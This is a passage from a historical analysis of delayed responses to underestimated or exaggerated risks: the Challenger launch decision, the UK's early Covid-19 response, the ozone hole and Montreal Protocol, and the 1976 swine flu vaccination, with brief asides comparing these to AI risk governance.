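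Meanwhile damage was becoming more common. Inspectors found damage or overheating on two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15, counting the joints at the boosters' nozzles. Part of the cause was probably a safety check in which technicians tested the rings of each assembled joint with compressed air. From 41-B onwards they raised the pressure in the field joints from 50 or 100 pounds per square inch to 200. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol concluded in 1984 that the air was blowing holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. NASA headquarters asked for a review of the seals that April. Thiokol proposed a plan in May, but the final response came only in August 1985, after eight more shuttle flights.

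### The conference call

Forecasters predicted unusually cold weather for Florida on the morning of Challenger's launch. On a conference call the evening before, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold rubber might not seal the joints in time. According to the Presidential Commission, the company at first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. The joint temperature at launch was 31°F, just below freezing.

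The engineers had a physical reason for concern, but their flight data looked ambiguous. The flight at 53°F had the most extensive damage, yet gas had also passed two rings at 75°F. Ground tests had shown no damage at temperatures as low as 40°F, although workers had assembled those motors horizontally, unlike the ones that flew. A chart of only the flights with damage has points scattered from 53°F to 75°F in no obvious pattern.

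After the accident, the Presidential Commission published that chart beside another that added the 16 undamaged flights, all at 66°F or above. All four colder flights had field-joint damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If damage had occurred at random, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. The dividing line between colder and warmer flights was chosen after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. But the higher air pressure used in the leak check does not explain the pattern. Among the 15 flights checked at that pressure, all four cold ones had damage, and only two of the 11 warmer ones did.

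Nobody on the call made this comparison. Marshall's managers called the evidence inconclusive and challenged the recommendation. During a break that Thiokol requested, its executives overruled the engineers, and the company then told NASA to go ahead. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that people at such meetings normally had to show that a flight was safe, but this time the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the engineers could not prove that, and nobody could prove that the rings would seal at 31°F. Under the usual rule, the lack of evidence would have been a reason to wait.

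The officials who gave final approval did not know about the dispute. Stanley Reinartz, a Marshall manager on the call, had not passed on the engineers' concerns, according to the Online Ethics Center. The Commission learned of the call from Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had joined it from the launch site.

### Flawed decision or accepted procedure

The Presidential Commission called the decision to launch "flawed" and thought it highly unlikely that the final decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission also found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

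The Commission's explanation also included pressure to keep to the launch schedule. According to Feynman, when engineers could not meet strict safety criteria in time for a flight, officials loosened the criteria, often with arguments that sounded logical. The original rule for the main engines limited a part to half the running time that two test samples had survived. In one test, turbine blades had cracked by the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, yet officials made that the limit for all such blades. Challenger was due to fly with an engine that would be close to the limit by the end of the mission.

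The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her view, managers largely followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each time the seals behaved unexpectedly, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found a technical reason to accept it and recorded their decision. They then judged the next case against the looser standard. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

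The handling of 41-B closely fits Vaughan's account, since the damage went through every level of review and was classed as an accepted risk. The silence over STS-2 and the 1983 waiver, which officials processed outside the formal control board, fit it less well. Missing information can explain why the most senior officials approved the launch, but not why managers at Marshall, who knew the history of the seals, argued for it. Vaughan's account explains the managers' position more convincingly.

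Feynman thought highly of how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software, one part of the programme where standards had not slipped. An independent group tested each new version as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found late as very serious. He saw no sign that the people involved were gradually fooling themselves, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

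### Would a better estimate have stopped the launch?

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's later risk model and 30 years of flights to recalculate the danger that earlier crews had faced. It put the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for STS-133, near the end of the programme (reported in Orr, 2015, *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*). Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of risk. Press figures from the same year are slightly higher, at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16 (reproduced in Pearlman, 2011, *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*).

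If the 1 in 12 figure is right, the managers' estimate was about 8,000 times too low and the engineers' was about eight times too low. Over the whole program, two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, but many of those flights came after NASA had made the vehicle safer. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

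John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme in 2011, said there had been "no way to know" the real risk at the time. That is fair for a figure like 1 in 10, which relies on knowing how Challenger failed and how a second shuttle, Columbia, failed in 2003. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis without that knowledge would have predicted. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the prediction would have been about 1 in 50. A count of earlier rocket failures, like Ullian's, gave much the same answer with far less work.

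A figure of 1 in 50 would probably not have stopped the launch. NASA officials had seen the record of earlier rockets and had explained in February 1985 why they thought it did not apply. No rule barred a shuttle from flying above a certain probability of failure. An average for all flights might have been a reason to redesign the boosters or ground the fleet, but it could not show the managers on the conference call that a cold morning was more dangerous than a warm afternoon. They needed an estimate of the risk at 31°F. Nobody had one, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. The chart of all the flights would have been more useful than a better average, because it would have strengthened the engineers' argument for waiting until the temperature rose.

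A realistic estimate could have changed more if managers had accepted it several years earlier. NASA had told the public that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Feynman thought the most serious consequence of such claims was that they encouraged ordinary citizens to fly. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was one of the seven people who died on Challenger.

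NASA did not fly another shuttle until September 1988, after redesigning the booster joints. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger reduced the total risk of losing a crew by about 40%. Ray had recommended redesigning the joint more than eight years before the accident, based on a test that had measured the fault, so nearly all of the delay was decision lag.

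## Covid-19 in the United Kingdom, January to March 2020

On 3 March 2020, when the British government published its plan for Covid-19, the country had 39 official cases. On 23 March the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, ordered the UK's first national lockdown. By then almost 300 people had died, more than 100 of them in the previous two days. *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, concluded that the UK government and those of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had done "too little, too late".

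Infections in Britain were doubling every few days, so an estimate that was right on Monday was far too low by Friday. The oil leak in the Gulf and the risk of a shuttle flight did not grow like this. Officials needed to know how many people had the virus and how fast that number was growing, and they underestimated both.

### Why the official count fell behind

The official count included only infections found by testing, and Britain could test few people. The Inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), also blames weak surveillance and a failure to assume that people without symptoms could spread the virus. By mid-March the shortage of tests had ended community testing.

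The UK had 590 confirmed cases of Covid-19 on 12 March, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to increase in UK case numbers of COVID-19 to 590* (2020). Four days later, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the expert panel that advised ministers, thought there might be 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day, though with "great uncertainty", according to the minutes, *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus*.

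Hospital figures missed fewer serious cases but reflected an earlier stage of the epidemic. On 20 March, SPI-M-O, SAGE's modelling subgroup, warned in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions to intensive care. By the same reasoning, most patients entering intensive care that day had caught the virus two to three weeks before. In two weeks, daily infections grow sevenfold if they double every five days and 25-fold if they double every three. Modellers also received their data five to seven days late.

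Early testing concentrated on people arriving from places with known outbreaks, so it did little to find infections that travellers brought from elsewhere. According to East Devon Watch, a local blog, Devon became a national hotspot around 10 March through cases linked to children's skiing trips. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and co-chair of SAGE, later told the Inquiry that the group had not known how widely travellers had "seeded" the virus. An epidemic that starts from 100 infected travellers is between six and seven doublings ahead of one that starts from a single traveller, or about 20 days if cases double every three days.

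The same gaps affected SAGE's comparison with Italy, where the epidemic was more advanced. On 10 March, in *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020), the group put the UK four to five weeks behind Italy. Three days later, in *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), it said that late data had led it to underestimate the number of cases, and that the UK might be "further ahead on the epidemic curve". Data that are five to seven days old understate cases by a factor of 2 to 2.6 if cases double every five days, and by a factor of 3 to 5 if they double every three. According to the Inquiry's summary, cases turned out to be "several times higher" than SAGE had estimated, which fits the faster growth better.

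### What a week's delay costs

A week's delay multiplies infections by about 2.6 (2^(7/5)) if they double every five days, and by about 5 (2^(7/3)) if they double every three. The table starts from 5,000 new infections a day, the lower end of SAGE's range for 16 March, and assumes nothing slows the spread.

| Doubling time | New infections a day at the start | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
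| 5 days | 5,000 | 13,200 | 34,800 |
| 3 days | 5,000 | 25,200 | 127,000 |

If planners assume that infections double every five days when they actually double every three, then after two weeks they will have prepared for only a little more than a quarter of daily infections. The same error also undermines corrections for late data. Planners who know their figures are a week old will multiply them by 2.6, when they should multiply by 5. AI capabilities have doubled over months instead of days, which leaves more time to notice such an error.

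People are poor at judging exponential growth by intuition. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked participants to continue exponentially growing series of numbers. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct answer, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. This may partly explain why 39 cases did not alarm ministers. It is a weaker explanation for SAGE, whose modellers calculated the growth with equations but used too long a doubling time.

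### When advisers corrected the doubling time

Vallance told the Inquiry that a "new understanding" came on the weekend of 14 and 15 March, when advisers realised that the epidemic was larger and accelerating faster than anyone had expected. In July 2020, he had similarly told a House of Commons committee that the advice changed because the epidemic was doubling every three days "instead of six or seven days".

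James Annan, a climate scientist who had followed SAGE's work closely, disputed this in a letter to the Inquiry, posted on his blog, julesandjames (2023). He compared Vallance's evidence with the minutes and other documents from March 2020. In *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*, Peston (2020) adds two figures that Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and Michael Gove, a senior minister, gave outside SAGE.

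| Date in March 2020 | Who gave the figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | SAGE | 5–6 days |
| 16 | Vallance, on television | About 5 days |
| 17 | Ferguson, to Peston | 4.3 days |
| 18 | SAGE | 5–7 days |
| 20 | SPI-M-O | 3–5 days (intensive care cases) |
| 23 | SAGE | 3–4 days (intensive care patients) |
| 27 | Gove | 3–4 days |

Annan concludes that SAGE corrected its error only on 23 March, and suggests that Vallance confused the weekend of 14 and 15 March with the following one. The minutes support Annan on the doubling time. *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), from 18 March, says that a doubling time of five to seven days "continues to be reasonable", and *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), from 23 March, gives the shorter figure. Vallance is right that SAGE knew by 13 March that there were more cases than it had thought. The Inquiry leans towards Vallance's account, calling 13 March a "watershed"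 and saying that the epidemic was by then moving faster than SAGE had anticipated.

Minutes record what a group agreed, and some advisers may have suspected faster growth before the group did, as Ferguson's figure of 4.3 days suggests. But Johnson received the slower figure. When he announced new restrictions on 16 March, he said that without drastic action cases "could double every five or six days", according to a transcript from Rev (2020). Two days later Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England and SAGE's other co-chair, used the same figure in a paper to Johnson called "Protecting London".

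That paper, summarised in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), predicted when London would run out of intensive care beds if the existing restrictions had no effect. The city had 800 beds, and Covid-19 patients occupied just over 100. Three doublings in patient numbers would fill the beds in 15 days, on 2 April, if each doubling took five days, or in nine days, on 27 March, if each took three.

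Even the longer estimate was a reason to act at once, because if the existing restrictions weren't working, the beds could be full before anyone found out. According to the paper, SAGE would understand the restrictions' effect better in two to three weeks.

Published case counts had already shown signs of faster growth. Confirmed cases rose from 40 on 2 March to 456 on 11 March, doubling every 2.6 days. Sheila Bird, a biostatistician, commented on 12 March that growth had slowed to a factor of 1.6 every two days, possibly because the public had responded well to official advice. At that rate, the total would still double in about three days. Anyone could have calculated this from public figures eight days before SPI-M-O reported a range that included three days. SAGE did have grounds for caution, because confirmed cases also rise when the health service detects a larger share of infections.

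The date matters because it affects who was responsible for the last week before lockdown. If SAGE knew by 15 March that the epidemic was doubling every three days and pressed for fast action, ministers took a week to act fully on a correct estimate. If SAGE learned it between 20 and 23 March, ministers acted within about three days, and most of the delay before that was detection lag. Annan's quotations from the minutes fit the second reading better. On 18 March SAGE still expected the measures already announced to have "a significant effect" if people complied, and thought that closing schools could help bring the epidemic under control.

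### What ministers asked, and how advisers answered

At the start of March, the government aimed to slow a wave of infection that it did not believe it could prevent. Its plan took this assumption from the strategy for pandemic influenza. SAGE advised delaying restrictions until the epidemic was closer to its peak, partly to keep them short and limit social and economic harm. Whitty and Vallance also feared that the public would tire of restrictions, an idea the Inquiry found had "no grounding in behavioural science". According to another post by Annan on julesandjames, advisers worried too that strict early measures would push the wave into the following winter, when hospitals are busiest.

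This strategy made underestimating the epidemic more harmful because it tied the timing of restrictions to how far it had progressed. Advisers who thought the peak was further away than it was had a reason to wait. Waiting no longer made sense once they learned on 13 March that there were many more cases than they had thought, and modelling indicated that the epidemic would overwhelm the health service even with self-isolation and social distancing.

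The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, defended the group in its closing submission to the Inquiry. It said that SAGE's job was to answer the scientific questions that ministers and officials put to it, and that others were responsible for making policy and checking whether departments' plans would work. It also pointed out that on 25 February SAGE had discussed a package of measures with a realistic chance of reducing R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, to about 1. At that level an epidemic stops growing. The advice came with a warning that the measures would slow the epidemic without halting it.

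The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that SAGE gave high-quality advice very quickly, but that the government's failure to state clear objectives limited how useful the advice could be. Advisers who are asked how to flatten a peak will compare ways of flattening it, so ministers had to ask whether the country should tolerate the peak at all, or someone had to raise the question uninvited. The Government Office for Science gives a contrasting example from early 2021, when ministers asked for the scientific basis of a safe route out of lockdown. SAGE could then advise them to leave about five weeks between steps so that they could see the effect of each.

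Some scientists tried to bypass the formal channels. On 10 March, Ferguson emailed Ben Warner, a Downing Street adviser, an Imperial College paper on when to introduce restrictions, and was anxious for Johnson to see and understand it. Counsel described the email at a UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) hearing in November.

The wording of the minutes may have softened the warning that did go through the formal channels. *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2020), a version marked as sensitive, said that "we are further ahead" on the curve and called for household isolation and distancing for vulnerable people "as soon as practical". The version on the government's website said that "we may therefore be further ahead" and called for the measures "soon". Both added that the UK remained on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak". A country further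 along the same curve should be closer to its peak, but a hurried minister could have concluded from that sentence that little had changed.

Advisers also made judgements that had little to do with data. Pym, the BBC's health editor, quotes the Inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March and that experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. According to the same passage, Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment, and thought it best to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry called this "the wrong approach".

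### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett accepted that a mandatory lockdown should have started a week earlier. She cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March reduced first-wave deaths in England, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000.

The Inquiry's evidence includes a model by Knock and colleagues (2021). They combined several sources of data on the epidemic in every region of England, allowing for each source's biases, and estimated how transmission, hospital admissions and deaths had changed over time. They then used the model to calculate how many people would have died if the first lockdown had started earlier or later, if it had been shorter or longer, or if restrictions on care home visits had been more or less effective.

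A rough check suggests that 48% is a reasonable figure. If deaths after lockdown were proportional to the number of infections when it began, starting a week earlier would have cut them by 62% at a doubling time of five days and by 80% at three. A cut of 48% corresponds to infections doubling about every seven and a half days during that week. Growth may well have been that slow, because the government had advised people on 16 March to isolate and keep their distance, and closed schools and hospitality businesses from the 20th. Lockdown also protected some people less than others. The Independent's *Covid* describes a study in which transmission kept increasing in care homes while it fell in the general population.

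The most serious objection to the estimate rests on the same slowing. The intensive care figures SAGE had on 23 March reflected infections from late February and early March, so nobody could yet tell whether the advice of 16 March had worked. If infections were already levelling off, the legal order to stay at home contributed less to ending the wave, and issuing it earlier would have saved fewer lives than estimated by a model that attributes most of the fall to lockdown. Hallett partly allows for this, saying that if the government had introduced the restrictions of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter and "conceivably" unnecessary. Earlier advice may therefore be a better comparison than an earlier lockdown, but the figure of 23,000 does not measure the effect of earlier advice.

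People might also have complied less a week earlier, when fewer had died. And because the count stops on 1 July, it leaves out people whom an earlier lockdown would have protected in spring but who would have caught the virus in autumn. Vaccination began in December, so delaying their infection would have saved some of these people, but not all. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) also modelled earlier restrictions in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, and described the role of timing in Britain's high death rate as a matter of debate.

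Other critics object to judging the decision by what people learned later. Honigsbaum, in *Lockdown Redux*, thinks the risk of disaster was clear by the second week of March, but says there was no way to know whether the Imperial College model was accurate or whether the health service would be overwhelmed. The Government Office for Science argues that second-guessing single decisions has limited value, because the next pandemic will involve a different pathogen and different people. It would rather ask how better data and a working system of testing and tracing would have changed the advice. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, dismissed the Inquiry as a mix of "cover-ups and rewriting of history".

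### A lost February

The corrections in March do not explain the delay in February 2020, which Hallett called "a lost month". On 29 January COBR, the government's crisis committee, had already adopted a "reasonable worst-case scenario" of more than 800,000 deaths and told departments to start planning. Hallett writes in *Module 2 Report* that all four governments knew up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in such a scenario. Yet COBR and the Cabinet did not meet during the mid-February school holidays, and Johnson did not chair COBR until 2 March.

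Ministers had a high enough estimate, as the Coast Guard did in the Gulf, but in the Inquiry's view they failed to appreciate that the worst case was becoming more likely. People can plan for a worst case on paper while privately expecting something milder. Johnson, who was sceptical after earlier disease scares, was optimistic that the virus would come to nothing. Officials had also misleadingly assured him that the country's plans were robust. If the evidence justified urgent preparation by the end of January, as the Inquiry believes, the following month was almost entirely decision lag.

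In March, by contrast, correct figures would probably have led to earlier action, because the response to new estimates was quick. Restrictions came three days after SAGE recognised that it had underestimated the number of cases, and lockdown came three days after SPI-M-O reported the shorter doubling time. Vallance told the Inquiry that not knowing the spread or the doubling time was a major reason why SAGE did not make its 16 March recommendations on 10 March. He had an interest in that explanation, since it puts more of the blame on the data than on the advisers' judgement, and Whitty's reluctance to abandon containment suggests that there might have been some resistance to acting on correct figures. It seems reasonable to think that they would have brought action forward by several days, perhaps a week.

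Slow decision-making also lengthened the detection lag. Britain could not measure the epidemic in March partly because it had not expanded testing in February, when it already knew how serious the threat might be.

The UK Government (2026) said in its 25 March reply to the Inquiry that it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations, but it declined to make assessments of the effect on children's rights a legal requirement. It pointed to crisis guidance, revised in 2025, that by default divides decisions between a Cabinet committee for strategy and one for operations. In a long emergency, a central taskforce would coordinate data and analysis for both. These arrangements could shorten decision lag by making clear who has to decide. They will reduce detection lag only if testing and surveillance give the taskforce timely data.

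The government also promised to publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as soon as practicably possible" in a future emergency, but kept the right to withhold some. In 2020 publication began on 29 May, more than two months after lockdown began. When Johnson gave a doubling time of five or six days on 16 March, outsiders could not read the minutes behind it. Reading them might have helped outsiders challenge the figure while it still guided policy.

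## Two contrasting cases: the ozone layer in the 1980s and swine flu in 1976

Governments sometimes act fairly quickly even when they underestimate a danger, and sometimes they act quickly on a warning that proves exaggerated. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although the official forecasts had missed a severe loss of ozone already under way over Antarctica. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an influenza epidemic that never came.

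### Forecasts that missed Antarctica

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage it. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

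The US National Academy of Sciences forecast what share of its ozone the world would eventually lose if companies kept releasing CFCs at about the 1970s rate. It estimated 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. The estimates fell as chemists revised the reaction speeds in their models, so by early 1985 the danger looked smaller in official estimates than it had for years.

On 16 May 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. Ozone there in early spring had fallen by almost 50% in ten years, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*. The academy had forecast a world average many decades ahead, while Farman measured one place in one season, so comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate the error. But the forecasts were badly wrong for Antarctica, because the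 models left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles that form only in extreme cold. These reactions let chlorine destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns in spring. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* says that even the possibility of an ozone hole was "unappreciated" before 1974.

An earlier sign had attracted little notice. In 1984 Shigeru Chubachi of the Japan Meteorological Agency told a conference in Greece that another Antarctic station, Syowa, had recorded extremely low ozone on many days in the spring of 1982. According to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, scientists recognised the full significance of his data only after Farman's paper. Chubachi had reported a single unusual season, not a decline over many years like the one in Farman's record.

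### The satellite readings that NASA flagged

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since late 1978. In the popular version of the story, its computers discarded the data that showed the ozone hole. NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* similarly says that the software flagged and set aside readings far from the expected values, so the team overlooked them.

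RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, calls the popular version "mostly true, but not quite". The software did flag any reading below 180 Dobson units, which measure how much ozone lies overhead. A layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level would be 100 units. RealClimate explains that the limit was set there because nobody had observed a value below 200 before 1983. An older satellite's data had already been processed with a similar limit. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies recalls that in 1978 he plotted where the processing of that satellite's data from 1970 and 1971 had failed. One category of failure was "climatologically unreasonable" ozone, below about 200 units.

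The flag marked readings as doubtful without deleting them. Members of the Nimbus-7 team have recalled that in mid-1984, while processing the data for October 1983, they noticed a surge of flagged readings clustered over Antarctica. They checked these against the ground station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units. The station's reading was wrong, but the scientists had good reason to hesitate when a trusted instrument contradicted theirs. In August 1985, after Farman had published, team member Pawan Bhartia showed a satellite map of the hole at a conference in Prague. Bhartia (2018) described the discovery as a "Black Swan", an event that seems very improbable beforehand and has a major effect.

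By the team's account, the delay came from slow processing, an expectation that such low values meant a faulty instrument, and an incorrect cross-check. Software had not silently deleted the data, so a rule to keep all readings would not have prevented the delay. Without the cross-check, NASA might have announced the hole in the second half of 1984, up to ten months before Farman and before the Vienna Convention of March 1985. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, 20 nations agreed in that convention to protect the ozone layer, but it set no cuts in CFCs. News of the hole might have strengthened the position of the countries that wanted cuts, though scientists could not yet have explained what caused it.

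### A treaty that scheduled its own revision

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after Farman's paper. The Open University points out that they did so before there was evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and without any definitive example of harm to people or ecosystems. It says the hole helped to galvanise governments, but some of the negotiators say it played little part. They could justify cuts without it, because CFC use was growing and the chemicals would remain in the atmosphere for decades. In the treaty's preamble, which the European Environment Agency quotes, the parties said they were determined to take "precautionary measures".

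The first cuts, which halved production, would not have stopped chlorine from building up, because it would still have entered the atmosphere faster than it was removed. But the Protocol required governments to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environment, and the available technology and its costs. Governments could then tighten the limits on chemicals already listed through an "adjustment", which bound every party without new ratification. To add a chemical, they needed an "amendment", which each country had to ratify.

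| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels, cut of 20% from mid-1993 and of 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | End of production by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Cut of 75% from 1994, end of production by 1996 |

Under the 1987 limits, industrial countries could have produced about 13 years' worth of output at 1986 levels between 1990 and the end of 2009. The Copenhagen limits reduced that to about four and a half years' worth, apart from small exemptions.

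Unlike AI rules that tie action to a particular test result, the reviews required governments to meet on a set date whatever the latest measurements showed, so nobody had to prove an emergency before reopening the question. This schedule shortened the decision lag, but it was not the only reason for the revisions. Farman reports in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that ministers meeting in Brussels in March 1989, a year before the first scheduled review, had accepted the need to end production of the listed CFCs. The scientific assessments also began before the treaty. A chronology from the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, lists them in 1981, 1985, 1988, 1991 and 1994. A university case study for REF 2021, Britain's assessment of research quality, says that the assessments shaped the treaty's adjustments and amendments. Universities write such case studies to show that their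 own research had influence, but the sequence of dates fits the claim.

Other circumstances also made a fast response possible. A few dozen companies made almost all of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter, so governments had few firms to regulate. Some uses already had cheap substitutes. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, when manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder, but the big chemical companies expected to develop and sell replacements. In a review of the European Environment Agency's 2001 study of early warnings, the toxicologist R. L. Maynard noted that the decision is straightforward if a safer alternative adds little to costs. The satellite maps also let the public see the damage, which a forecast of 2 to 4% could not do.

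A correct forecast in the early 1980s might have brought the treaty forward by a year or two, since the European Community resisted strict controls while the estimates were falling. But the response did not depend heavily on the forecast. Governments acted while it was still too low, and although the terms they accepted were too weak, they had already agreed when to review them. Even so, the treaty came 13 years after Rowland and Molina's warning. Farman credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the prospect that the world might escape serious harm.

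### Swine flu: the odds that nobody passed on

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one of them died after a forced march. They had a new strain of influenza that resembled the virus behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 study, Hansen and Tickner describe why the Fort Dix outbreak alarmed experts. New strains had typically appeared at a low level late in one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next. One hypothesis was that major epidemics came every 11 years, so the next was due in 1977. Another was that virulent strains returned after 60 or 70 years. Experts also thought that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The outbreak fitted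 all these ideas, but they were based on a handful of past epidemics.

The Center for Disease Control (CDC) consulted its vaccine advisers in March. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, found that the advisers had privately put the chance of an epidemic at anywhere from 2 to 20% but had not given officials these figures. The CDC's director, David Sencer, described a "strong possibility" in his memo to Washington. David Mathews, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, then told the White House budget director that there was evidence of a major epidemic that autumn and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

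"Strong possibility" was as easy to misread as the "serious possibility" that Kent had approved in 1951, but these readers took it to mean a higher risk than the experts intended. In a briefing paper for President Gerald Ford, the budget office did ask how likely the virus was to return. Ford met leading scientists on 24 March, and they voted unanimously for mass vaccination. According to Hansen and Tickner, many of them felt that Ford had already decided and the discussion was a formality. He announced the programme the same day and asked Congress for $135 million.

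Ford might well have gone ahead even if he had known the odds. He later said, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it." The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, then, ignoring inflation, the planned $135 million would have been worth spending on financial grounds alone if the chance of an epidemic was above about 4% using the 1957 figure, or 7% using the 1968 one. Both thresholds are within the experts' range.

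The odds mattered more for a cheaper option that the government barely considered. One adviser, wary of injecting 200 million people with foreign material, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes show no real discussion of this. By one account, Sencer and a few others talked it over during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had some evidence for that, since in 1957 health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. Waiting made little sense if the experts thought an epidemic nearly certain, but if they saw at least a four-in-five chance of no epidemic, they had good reason to examine whether a stockpile could be distributed faster.

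New evidence soon suggested that the virus was less dangerous than feared. Researchers in England gave it to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. They concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and mass vaccination unnecessary. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Six volunteers were too few to settle the question, but there was still no second outbreak. The government continued its vaccination programme.

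The vaccine then caused a problem. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, including six deaths. The rate was about one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among the rest. The CDC suspended the programme after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. Federal and state agencies had spent about $124 million, and the more than 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost the government another $100 million.

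Neustadt and Fineberg thought health officials had been too confident in theories built on little evidence, had committed in March to more than they needed to, and had not planned for reconsidering. Sencer said he and his colleagues did reconsider three times, but they had not agreed beforehand what evidence would make them stop. Hansen and Tickner are more forgiving. They argue that even with hindsight it is "not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong, since the virus could have killed millions if it had returned.

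Both judgements can be right. One quiet winter cannot show that the experts' odds were too high, although the prediction that reached the White House clearly was. Making the vaccine was a reasonable precaution, but the case for giving it to everyone at once was much weaker.

### How common are false alarms?

The European Environment Agency tried to learn from such errors in two large studies. For the first, in 2001, experts described 14 well-known hazards, including asbestos, overfishing and CFCs. They asked when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, what it cost and what others could learn. In many cases years or decades passed between the warning and effective action. Many of these experts had taken part in the events they described, and Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs.

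All 14 cases were "false negatives", meaning that governments had treated something harmful as harmless. The European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit false alarms as well, but found none of the suggestions suitable. The agency explains in the introduction to its 2013 study that the study was partly meant to fill that gap.

For that study Hansen and Tickner drew on work they had published earlier with a third researcher. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for cases that someone had called a false alarm, and found 88. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not what they had feared. To judge this they looked first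 at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, then at individual studies. Sorting the published list by category gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
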